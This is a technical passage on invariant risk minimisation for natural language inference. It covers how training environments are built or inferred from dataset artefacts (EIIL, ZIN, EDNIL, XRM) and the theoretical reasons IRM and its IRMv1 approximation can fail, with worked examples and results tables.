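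An artefact-only model should not score the pairs it was trained on, because it may have memorised their labels, and nearly all the pairs would then look aligned. Dranker and colleagues therefore used four-fold cross-validation. They divided the training set into four parts, trained the model on three, used it to score the fourth, and repeated this until every part was scored. Each pair's score vector $q$ contains the model's probabilities for the three labels.

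A pair counts as artefact-free if its scores are close to uniform, which means that their total variation distance from one third each is below a threshold $t_1$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left|q_k - \frac{1}{3}\right| < t_1$$

Any other pair is aligned if the label with the highest score is correct and misaligned if it is not. To keep only pairs on which the artefact clearly favours one label, Dranker and colleagues dropped those whose two highest scores differed by no more than a second threshold, $t_2$. They used $t_1 = 0.205$ and $t_2 = 0.5$ for hypothesis artefacts, and 0.11 and 0.4 for overlap artefacts. These are four invented pairs, all labelled contradiction, with the thresholds for hypothesis artefacts:

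| Scores for entailment, neutral, contradiction | Distance from uniform | Gap between top two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.15 | Artefact-free |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.45 | Dropped |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 | Aligned |
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.75 | Misaligned |

Dranker and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement, so that each set kept enough pairs and the share of aligned pairs was close to the artefact-only model's accuracy. An "artefact-free" pair can therefore still contain a weak clue, or one the model cannot detect.

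The last step is to sample from the three sets. An environment of 100,000 pairs with a prevalence of 0.82 contains 82,000 pairs with the artefact, and the chosen strength determines how many of them are aligned.

| Strength | Aligned | Misaligned | Artefact-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 57,400 | 24,600 | 18,000 |
| 0.9 | 73,800 | 8,200 | 18,000 |

The main experiment on hypothesis artefacts used these two strengths, but the environments also differed in prevalence. It was 0.68 in the environment with strength 0.7 and 0.96 in the other, with an average of 0.82.

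### What the procedure costs

Much of the data is lost along the way, especially in experiments that control both quantities. These are the approximate numbers of training pairs that Dranker and colleagues had at each stage:

| | Hypothesis artefacts, SNLI | Overlap artefacts, MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 550,000 | 393,000 |
| Left after sorting | 380,000 | 300,000 |
| Main experiment | 305,000 | 245,000 |
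| Experiments that varied strength | 152,000 | 145,000 |
| Experiments that varied prevalence | 134,000 | 87,000 |

The number of misaligned pairs often limits how large the environments can be. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, sorted 100,000 SNLI pairs in a similar way and found 67% aligned, 16% misaligned and 17% artefact-free. If two environments have the same size and prevalence, and strengths of 0.5 and 0.7, then 40% of their combined artefact pairs must be misaligned. With 16,000 misaligned pairs, the two environments can contain only 40,000 artefact pairs in total, which leaves 43,000 aligned pairs unused.

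The sorting also affects how reliable the labels are in each environment. In SNLI's test set, only three of the five annotators agreed on the label for 31% of the misaligned pairs, compared with 11% of the aligned pairs and 19% of the artefact-free ones. If the training pairs are similar, about 17% of the labels are disputed in this way in the environment with strength 0.7, and about 14% in the environment with strength 0.9. The relation between a sound inference and the label, which IRM is supposed to find constant, would then be slightly weaker in the 0.7 environment.

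### Does this defeat the purpose?

IRM is appealing partly because users do not have to specify which feature is spurious, but this procedure starts from a known artefact. The knowledge required is fairly general, because a hypothesis-only model learns which words predict the label without being given a list. However, that model cannot detect artefacts based on word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, and the environments built from its scores are not designed to vary that overlap. Researchers who have an artefact-only model can also use it to correct the main model directly, without environments.

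Using groupings that come with the data, such as genre or source, avoids the need to train an artefact-only model or discard pairs. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) uses several datasets as environments, and treats the body of a language model as the representation and its output layers as the classifier. For NLI, it is difficult to find groups across which the artefacts vary but the labels keep the same meaning. The artefacts probably vary too little across MultiNLI's genres, because the clues in the hypotheses carry over almost unchanged to unfamiliar genres.

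Combining datasets from different sources gives more variation. For example, SNLI's hypothesis clues are useless on JOCI. But annotators can also use the labels differently from one source to another, as they may have done for neutral and contradiction in SNLI and SICK. IRM might then discard sound features as well. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, point out that even when there is abundant information about where the data came from, it is unclear how best to use it to define environments.

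### Inferring environments from a biased model

Creager and colleagues proposed a method called EIIL that infers the environments instead. Its inputs are the pooled examples, their labels and a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually one trained by ERM. EIIL keeps the reference model fixed and gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. It then adjusts these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible:

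$$\max_q \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\cdot\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\|$$

The output is two environments across which the reference model's predictions are as unstable as possible. A new model then trains on these environments with IRM or a similar method.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the artefact, the best split puts all aligned examples in one environment and all misaligned examples in the other, giving strengths of 100% and 0%. In the two-feature example, the artefact-only predictor's squared slopes would add up to about 2.24 with this split, compared with 0.015 for strengths of 80% and 90%. IRM would therefore have a much clearer signal. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached a test accuracy of 68.4% with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones.

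EIIL depends on a reference model that relies on the artefact. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. When they flipped more than 20% of labels, colour was the better predictor in training, ERM learned colour, and EIIL matched or exceeded IRM with the original environments. When they flipped fewer than 10%, ERM learned the digit's shape, so EIIL treated that stable feature as the one to remove and failed.

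An NLI model trained by ERM is a doubtful reference because it uses both artefacts and the premise. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, found another problem when they ran EIIL's inference step on MultiNLI. The ratio of examples with one label to examples with another was 2.87 in one inferred environment and 0.17 in the other. This difference in label balance makes even a stable feature look unstable. Suppose a feature is right 75% of the time for both labels, so it triples the odds of the label it points to. When it points to the first label, that label's probability is about 90% in one environment and 34% in the other. No single classifier is optimal in both, so IRM would penalise the feature.

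Chen and colleagues also prove that the split can miss an artefact when there are several. For example, suppose two artefacts are right on 90% and 80% of the pairs, and their errors are independent given the label. A reference model that sees both will follow the stronger one. Separating the model's correct predictions from its mistakes makes the stronger artefact right on every pair in one environment and none in the other, but the weaker artefact is still right on 80% of the pairs in each, so IRM keeps it. NLI data contains many artefacts of different strengths, so this case is probably common.

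Chen and colleagues' alternative uses the reference model's predictions to divide the examples into groups within which prediction and label are statistically independent. It then weights the examples so that every group has the same label proportions. They report that it consistently outperformed EIIL on image classification and NLI, with four invariance penalties. Their guarantee still assumes an ideal reference model that captures the spurious features.

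### Why pooled data is not enough

Every method of this kind needs some such assumption. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone cannot reveal which features are stable. Their example has two features, A and B, whose errors are independent given the label. In the pooled data, A agrees with the label 75% of the time and B 85%. Two different pairs of equally large environments could have produced these data:

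| | A in the two environments | B in the two environments | Stable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% | A |
| Second possibility | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% | B |

The pooled data are identical in both cases, so a method that receives nothing else must return the same model for both, and that model is wrong for at least one. Lin and colleagues extend this result to any distribution that mixes such environments, because a process with different stable features could always have produced the same distribution. Likewise, a method given only the pooled SNLI pairs cannot determine whether the negation word or the comparison with the premise is the artefact, though people can because they know what the labels mean.

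To test the argument, Lin and colleagues made a second version of Colored MNIST in which colour is stable and shape is spurious. These are the test accuracies:

| Method | Environments given? | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL in effect assumes that the feature a model prefers under ordinary training is the spurious one. This is only partly right for NLI. Negation words are an easy cue to learn, but the fact that a dog is an animal is also easy to learn, and training on a split based on what the reference model gets right would discourage the model from using either.

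### Adding information about each example

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring an additional variable $Z$ for each example, such as the time or place of its collection. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the examples among $K$ environments, together with a representation and a classifier that work across them:

$$\min_{w,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\; R(w\circ\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[R_{\rho,k}(w\circ\Phi) - R_{\rho,k}(w_k\circ\Phi)\Big]$$

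Here $R_{\rho,k}$ is the loss on the examples assigned to environment $k$, and $w_k$ is a classifier trained for that environment alone. The bracket measures how much the loss in environment $k$ would fall if it had its own classifier. ZIN searches for the split that makes these reductions largest while training the representation to make them small. It outputs both the split and the trained model.

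Whether this works depends on $Z$. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the lowest cross-entropy loss that any classifier can reach from the features $X$. Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the stable features $X_v$ under two main conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every split } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for each spurious feature } X_s \text{ and some split } \rho$$

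The first condition is that $Z$ must not help predict the label once the stable features are known. If it does, ZIN discards some of the stable features. The second is that $Z$ must expose each spurious feature in at least one split, because ZIN keeps any spurious feature that $Z$ does not expose. The label cannot serve as $Z$, and neither can an example's position in the dataset, because position allows the environment to be chosen separately for every example. EIIL chooses environments this way, so it isn't guaranteed to preserve the stable features.

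Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on synthetic data, house prices, face photographs and satellite data, but not on NLI. The face experiment involved recognising smiles, which correlated with gender in the training data. ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6% with one other annotation of the photographs as $Z$, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. ERM also scored 47.6%, and IRM with environments based on gender scored 75.0%.

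For NLI, the identity of the worker who wrote the hypothesis might be a suitable $Z$. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, so knowing the worker reveals almost nothing about the label, while writing habits presumably differ between workers. However, if nearly all workers use negation for contradictions equally often, splitting the data by worker would not expose that artefact.

### A network with one head per environment

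Huang and colleagues proposed EDNIL, which needs neither additional information nor a strongly biased reference model. Its inputs are the pooled examples, their labels and a number of environments. One network has a shared encoder and a separate output layer, or head, for each environment. An example goes to the environment whose head predicts its label best:

$$P(e \mid x, y) = \frac{e^{-\ell_e(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{e'} e^{-\ell_{e'}(x,y)/\tau}}$$

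Here $\ell_e$ is the loss of head $e$, and the constant $\tau$ controls how decisive the assignment is. Suppose that, for a contradiction with a negation word, one head gives the correct label a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. With $\tau = 1$, the example belongs to the first head's environment with probability 90%.

Training encourages the heads to specialise, but two additional terms restrict how they do so. One discourages environments that differ in their label proportions. Without it, the heads can divide the examples by label. On an income-prediction dataset, removing this term lowered the worst-case accuracy from 77.5% to 41.3%, about the same as ERM. The other term uses a second model, trained with IRM on the inferred environments. It keeps that model's loss similar across environments, so that the split does not follow features the model already treats as stable. The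 two models take turns updating.

EDNIL assumes that the differences between the heads come from spurious features, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not fit the process they assume. They tested EDNIL on their 100,000 SNLI pairs with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For comparison, they ran IRM on two environments made with a hypothesis-only model, one with all the aligned pairs and one with all the misaligned pairs.

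| Method | Artefact-free | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 94.7% | 52.6% |
| EIIL | 74.2% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| EDNIL | 74.3% | 94.2% | 54.5% |
| IRM with artefact-based environments | 74.0% | 92.3% | 56.9% |

On the misaligned pairs, EIIL was slightly less accurate than ERM, while EDNIL was 1.9 points more accurate, with a standard deviation of about one point for each method. Using the known artefact to define the environments raised accuracy by 4.3 points over ERM, more than inferring them with either method.

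### Tuning without known groups

Methods that infer environments can still depend on human group labels if researchers use those labels to tune them. In Creager and colleagues' test on toxic comments, EIIL raised accuracy on the worst group from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the researchers had tuned all methods on validation data with group labels. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) argue that relying on such labels defeats the purpose of discovering environments. On a set of bird images, they found that earlier methods reached 79% accuracy on the worst group if the reference model stopped training at exactly the right time, and 68% otherwise.

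XRM trains two copies of a classifier on separate random halves of the data. During training, each example's label may switch to the answer of the copy that has not trained on it. With three labels and a confidence of $p$ in that answer, the probability of switching to it is $(p - 1/3) \times 3/2$, or 85% when $p$ is 0.9. Switching labels reinforces whatever easy rule both copies have found. XRM then puts an example in one environment if either copy gets its original label wrong, and in the other if both are right. It chooses the settings that switch the most labels, which requires no group annotations.

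Pezeshki and colleagues used XRM's environments on MultiNLI with GroupDRO, a training method that focuses on the group with the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.6% when only class labels defined the groups, 72.1% with XRM's groups and 73.4% with human annotations. This NLI result is better than EIIL's, but it does not show that IRM would benefit equally, because it comes from GroupDRO. XRM also assumes that confident mistakes on unseen examples come from spurious features, but in NLI some will come from disputed labels or difficult inferences.

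More recent work extends these methods but still relies on assumptions. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) addresses data in which each example is a trajectory of a changing system and neither the environments nor their number is known. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, build on ZIN's objective and let the penalty weight change during training, in competition with the representation. They attribute the failures of an earlier IRM variant partly to its fixed form of penalty and partly to training environments that were not diverse enough.

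## Why the method can fail even in principle

IRM needs environments in which the artefacts vary, but having them does not guarantee that it works. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that even with unlimited data from every environment, the best solution to the IRM problem often uses unstable features.

### Too few environments

In their model, the data arise in three steps. First comes a label $y$, which is 1 with probability $\eta$ and −1 otherwise. The label then sets the average of two groups of features:

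$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_u \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The mean and variance of the stable features $z_c$ are the same in every environment, while those of the unstable features $z_u$ depend on the environment $e$. A function $f$ mixes both groups into the input $x = f(z_c, z_u)$, from which a model could in principle recover $z_c$ and $z_u$.

Let $E$ be the number of training environments and $d_u$ the number of unstable features. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a sharp threshold for linear $f$ and linear representations. If $E > d_u$, then apart from degenerate cases every non-empty predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the unstable features. If $E \le d_u$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some predictor satisfies the constraint, uses unstable features and has a lower risk than the best stable predictor. IRM minimises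 risk among the predictors that satisfy its constraint, so it ranks this predictor above the best stable one.

The threshold comes from counting equations. The predictor uses a weighted sum of the unstable features, $p^\top z_u$, with weights of unit length for which

$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu \quad \text{in every training environment}$$

for some constant $\tilde\mu$. The best coefficient for this sum is then $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere. Each environment adds one equation and there are $d_u$ weights to choose, so a solution exists until the environments outnumber the weights.

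The smallest nontrivial case has two environments and two unstable features. Suppose there is also one stable feature with a mean of 1, all variances are 1, and the two labels are equally common. The unstable features have means of 1.5 and 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 and 1.5 in the second. The best coefficient for a single feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. For the first unstable feature, this is 3 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and for the second feature it is 1 and 3, so neither is invariant alone. But their sum has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is 2 in both.

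| Predictor | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy if the unstable means change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 92% | 8% |
| Stable feature and the sum | 96% | 28% |

All three predictors satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the last. A linear model trained with ERM would also weight the two unstable features equally, by symmetry, so here ERM and IRM return the same predictor. The second row is an example of another result by Rosenfeld and colleagues, that a predictor using only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best stable one in training. A third environment with means of 1.5 and 1.5 would show that the sum is unstable, because its best coefficient there is 3.

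NLI data contains far more than two clues, but researchers usually build only two environments from it. How much this matters depends on how the clues vary between environments. In the example, the changes cancel because one clue weakens as the other strengthens. If all clues strengthen in roughly the same proportion, as they may when researchers vary one overall artefact strength, a model can cancel the changes only by subtracting one clue from another, which leaves little predictive power. A clue whose strength happens not to change is more dangerous, because a model can use it without cancelling anything.

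Kamath and colleagues give a more favourable result. They assume finitely many possible inputs and labels, whose probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that define an environment. (An analytic function's values in a small region determine it everywhere.) Under these assumptions, almost any two environments identify the same invariant predictors as the whole family of environments, because there are only finitely many ways to group the inputs and an unstable grouping would look stable across both environments only by coincidence. With continuous features, a model's weights can be tuned until the coincidence occurs. A language model computes continuous vectors, so it is closer to the case Rosenfeld and colleagues study. The favourable result also applies only to the full IRM problem. For the linear version behind IRMv1, the proof requires infinitely many training environments.

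### Different rules near and far from the training data

With a nonlinear representation, the method may fail even when there are more environments than unstable features, because a network can follow one rule near its training data and another elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor for environments in which the unstable features have variance 1. In the space of those features, each environment has one mean per label, and they place a ball around each mean. The representation outputs only the stable features inside the balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier uses the coefficients that ERM would choose.

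In many dimensions, nearly all examples from an environment lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_u}$ from their mean. Balls of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_u}$, with $\epsilon > 1$, therefore miss at most a tiny share of the training data:

$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_u \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

With 100 unstable features and $\epsilon = 2$, the predictor is identical to the best stable one on all but about 4 examples in a million. The gradient penalty shrinks with $p_\epsilon^2$, so it is negligible.

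Now suppose that the means in a new environment are at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_u}$ away from all the training means. The predictor then matches ERM on all but a share $q$ of the new examples, where

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

With two training environments and $\delta = 2$, $q$ is about 2%. If the unstable features also reverse strongly enough, and the training environments are similar enough for one set of coefficients to work in all of them, the error rate exceeds $97.5\% - q$, or about 95%.

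An NLI model of this kind would compare the two sentences when a pair resembled its training data, and rely on negation or word overlap when the pair was unfamiliar. No loss or penalty computed on the training pairs could reveal the second rule, because it hardly ever applies to them. The theorem shows that the IRM objective barely penalises such a model, but not that gradient descent finds one. ERM and every other method that trains a flexible network on the same data have the same weakness.

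Kamath and colleagues object that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise where each one lies. They also cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments covered nearly all the possible ones, ERM would do equally well and IRM would be unnecessary. This leaves out the case where the training environments overlap substantially but do not cover nearly all the possible ones. In the two-feature NLI example with artefact strengths of 80% and 90%, both training environments contain every combination of the features, so there is no unfamiliar region to exploit. But neither resembles an environment where the artefact is usually wrong, and in such an environment ERM fails while the invariant predictor does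 not.

Environments made by mixing the same SNLI pairs in different proportions overlap heavily. IRM is therefore more likely to work on new mixtures of SNLI pairs than on HANS, where many of the constructions are rare in the training data.

### What the gradient penalty overlooks

IRMv1 tests invariance with a single multiplier on the model's output. Kamath and colleagues change the percentages in the two-feature problem to show how this test can fail. The stable feature $x_1$ now matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments. The artefact $x_2$ matches it 80% of the time in the first and 75% in the second. The features and the label are all $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error.

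Consider the predictor $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Let $a = 0.8$ be the correlation of $x_1$ with the label and $b_e$ the correlation of $x_2$, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. The gradient in environment $e$ is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e$$

Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's gives $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. If $w_2 = 0$, the solutions are the empty predictor and the stable one, with $w_1 = 0.8$. If $w_2$ is not zero, then

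$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.331$$

Léon Bottou, who co-invented IRM, supplied this derivation. The solution with positive $w_2$ has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 approaches it as $\lambda$ grows. The next table shows why this solution passes the test, using examples where the stable feature points to the label $+1$.

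| | Model output | Average label, environment 1 | Average label, environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact agrees with the stable feature | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Artefact disagrees | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

An ideal predictor's output would equal the average label of the examples that receive it. This predictor's outputs are too high when the features agree and too low when they disagree, but these errors cancel in the overall gradient in both environments. The full IRM definition does not allow this cancellation, because it requires the average label for each output to be the same in both environments, and here the averages are 0.385 and 0.500.

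The following losses include a test environment in which the artefact is right only 10% of the time.

| Environment | ERM | Full IRM | IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training 2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 depends on the artefact more than ERM does and has a higher test loss. But the decisions of ERM, full IRM and IRMv1 all follow the stable feature here and are right 90% of the time, so the methods differ only in confidence. Adding training environments would not help as long as the artefact predicted the correct label more than 72% of the time in each.

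The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > 1/2$, meaning the stable feature is right more than about 85% of the time (or wrong that often). For cross-entropy with two labels, the threshold is about 92%. IRMv1 can therefore fail because the stable feature is very good. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with the new percentages and squared loss, IRM lost its advantage over ERM, and their test losses were about the same over 100 runs with random settings. IRM was clearly worse than ERM, as expected from the exact solutions, only when the network processed shape and colour separately. With cross-entropy, the failure was generally harder to see.

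Crowd workers label about 92% of MultiNLI pairs correctly, so a strong language model could come close to the cross-entropy threshold. The threshold is only a rough guide here, because NLI has three labels and many related features. The cancellation is a more general concern, since a fine-tuned model's overconfidence on aligned pairs could offset its underconfidence on misaligned ones and leave the penalty near zero. Researchers with an artefact-only model can detect this by comparing the fine-tuned model's confidence with its accuracy within each group.

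A defender of IRM can reply that the approximation causes the failure, since the full IRM problem has the right solution in this example. Kamath and colleagues call IRM a promising paradigm and ask for practical algorithms closer to the full definition.

But solving the full IRM problem can also give a poor predictor when there is more than one invariant predictor. In another of their examples, two features take the values −1, 0 and 1, and in every environment the average label is $0.3x_1$ given the first alone and $0.3x_2$ given the second alone. The way the features interact changes between environments, so no invariant predictor can use both. The second feature is zero with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment. Its loss is $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, while the first feature's loss is always 0.47. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM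 selects the second feature. As $\theta$ approaches its maximum of $1/3$, that feature is almost always zero and its predictor becomes useless. In NLI, IRM could fail in the same way by relying on a sound clue that is common in the training data but rare elsewhere.

### Why sampling error breaks exact invariance

All these calculations use exact probabilities, but real environments are finite samples. Suppose a stable feature's true accuracy is 75%. In a sample of 7,500 pairs, the observed accuracy has a standard error of half a percentage point, so two samples will almost never give the same value. Each sample then has a slightly different best classifier, and no useful predictor is exactly optimal in all of them.

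Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with three environments, using small changes to the percentages to imitate sampling error.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature right, exact | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Stable feature right, with error | 75.5% | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Artefact right, exact | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Artefact right, with error | 89.5% | 80.5% | 69.8% |

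Linear IRM finds the stable predictor when the percentages are exact, but when they contain errors, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfies the constraint. IRMv1 tolerates small violations of the constraint, so it gives similar results on both sets of percentages when $\lambda$ is small. As $\lambda$ grows, its solution for the noisy set suddenly jumps to zero.

The penalty weight has to be large enough to remove the artefact but small enough not to penalise sampling error, and the acceptable range widens as the data grows. With 100,000 pairs per environment, the standard error is about 0.14 points, far below a 20-point difference in artefact strength. Rare artefacts are harder to distinguish from sampling error, since only the few pairs that contain them provide evidence. One answer is to require the classifier to be only nearly optimal in each environment. Ahuja and colleagues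 proved finite-sample guarantees for a relaxed version of the linear constraint. For the full problem, Kamath and colleagues describe a practical method of this kind as an open challenge.

### When the network fits every training example

A large network can also make the penalty disappear by memorising. With two labels, let the margin $m$ be the logit for the correct label, positive when the prediction is right. The loss with the dummy multiplier $w$ is $\log(1 + e^{-wm})$, and its slope at $w = 1$ is

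$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

The exponential in the denominator grows much faster than the margin in the numerator. The table shows what happens in an environment where every example has the same margin.

| Margin | Loss | Size of the slope | Penalty with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.238 | 568 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 | Almost 0 |

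This calculation does not depend on which features the network uses. A network could use the negation artefact for aligned pairs and memorise the misaligned ones, and if all the margins were at least 10, it would count as almost perfectly invariant under IRMv1. The memorised exceptions would not help the network classify new pairs.

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that a low training loss guarantees a low penalty. The penalty uses the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to a multiplier on the model's output. If this slope changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the multiplier changes, and the total training loss is at most $\delta$, then the squared slope in every training environment is at most $2L\delta$. The bound holds because the loss cannot be negative. If it were steep while already close to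 zero, a small change in the multiplier would take it below zero. When the environments are similar, a model can reach a low loss with unstable features, so the penalty can be low even though the model relies on them.

The first experiment used a linear regression with five stable and five unstable inputs. Each environment had its own noise scale. The errors below are average squared differences between the learned and correct weights, which are 1 for the stable inputs and 0 for the unstable ones. The modified penalty counts the environment with the largest penalty more heavily, to imitate more varied environments.

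| Noise scales | IRMv1, stable weights | IRMv1, unstable weights | Modified, stable weights | Modified, unstable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.487 | 0.205 | 0.218 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.418 | 0.686 | 1.006 | 0.564 |

As the environments become more similar, IRMv1 recovers the weights less accurately. In the last row, its error on the stable weights exceeds 1, which is the error from ignoring the stable inputs. Because there are only ten weights to learn, the experiment shows the effect of too little variety between environments rather than the effect of memorisation.

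To test larger models, Yoshida and Slavakis trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on four datasets. The artefacts in the first two are artificial colours, and the other two combine images from different sources. The modified penalty in this table adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

| Test accuracy | ERM | IRMv1 | Modified IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
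| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

During the last 50 passes through the Colored MNIST data, the IRMv1 penalty was close to zero, but test accuracy was lower than with the modified penalties. Yoshida and Slavakis take this as evidence of overfitting to the training environments. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because an invariant model would also have a penalty near zero. A low training penalty is therefore a poor measure of success. The experiment does not show that the penalty had no effect, since IRMv1 still more than doubled ERM's accuracy on this dataset.

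Fitting every training example can also prevent invariance, independently of the penalty. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers with two training environments and more input features than examples. To fit every example with a margin, the classifier has to put substantial weight on individual training examples, and because these contain the spurious feature, the classifier comes to rely on it. For suitable signal strengths, they prove that any classifier that separates the training data with a margin has, with probability at least 99%, an error of 50% or more in some possible environment. An invariant classifier that separates the data exists, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the others. In the same setting, a two-stage method that does not require fitting every example finds an accurate, nearly invariant classifier.

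BERT has 110 million parameters, enough to memorise NLI pairs if it trains for long enough. Fine-tuning usually takes only a few passes through the data, which may leave enough loss for the penalty to act on. Defenders of IRM can therefore recommend switching on the penalty before the model has fitted all the training pairs, stopping early or limiting the model's capacity. Yoshida and Slavakis cite work in which pruning (removing some of a network's weights) made IRMv1 effective in large models. Measuring the penalty on held-out pairs from each training environment would be a better check than measuring it on the training pairs, because memorised answers do not carry over to new pairs.

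### When the stable relation changes too

Label noise can make even a stable feature's relation to the label differ between environments. Suppose that a model can use two features, with more labelling mistakes in the second environment:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of the sentences agrees with the label | 90% | 75% |
| Best logit for the comparison | 2.20 | 1.10 |
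| Artefact agrees with the label | 85% | 85% |
| Best logit for the artefact | 1.73 | 1.73 |

Only the artefact has the same best logit in both environments, so IRM would keep it and discard the comparison. The regression example used to introduce IRM avoided this problem, even though the noise variance doubled, because additive noise with mean zero doesn't change the best coefficient. Flipping a class label, however, changes the probability that the classifier has to predict.

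Even if the stable feature is equally reliable in every training environment, its reliability may change in new ones. Kamath and colleagues describe a continuous range of environments in which the stable feature is right 90% of the time in one part, but its reliability changes in the rest. A learner could not detect this change from training environments in the first part, even with infinitely many of them.

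Environments built from artefact scores probably differ somewhat in label quality. In the sorted SNLI data, the estimated share of disputed labels was about three points higher at an artefact strength of 0.7 than at 0.9. If half of the disputed labels were wrong, the accuracy of a perfect comparison of premise and hypothesis would differ by about 1.5 points between these environments, while the artefact's reliability would differ by 20 points. A moderate penalty could still distinguish the comparison from the artefact, but an exact constraint would rule out both. Combining datasets whose annotators apply the labels differently could create much larger differences.

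Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, give a formula for when such a separation is possible. In their simplified linear model, an idealised penalty removes a feature once its weight reaches

$$\lambda_{\text{remove}} = \frac{c^2/r - r}{v}$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the label, $r$ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights, and $v$ is the feature's sensitivity to the environment. Take $r = 0.1$, an artefact with $c = 0.7$ and $v = 0.10$, and a stable feature with $c = 0.5$ and $v = 0.02$. The artefact disappears at $\lambda = 48$ and the stable feature at 120, so any value between them works. If label noise raises the stable feature's sensitivity to 0.06, it disappears at 40, before the artefact, and no value works. The formula assumes that the true sensitivities are available, but Wang, He and Cui point out that finitely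 many training environments cannot determine them without further assumptions about structure or causes.

*DivIL* (2025) calls the loss of useful stable features "over-invariance" and lists a shortage of diverse environments as one cause. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) finds a related risk in penalising the difference between two losses. When one context has reliable labels and the other has noisy ones, training can reduce the objective while making the model worse in the reliable context.

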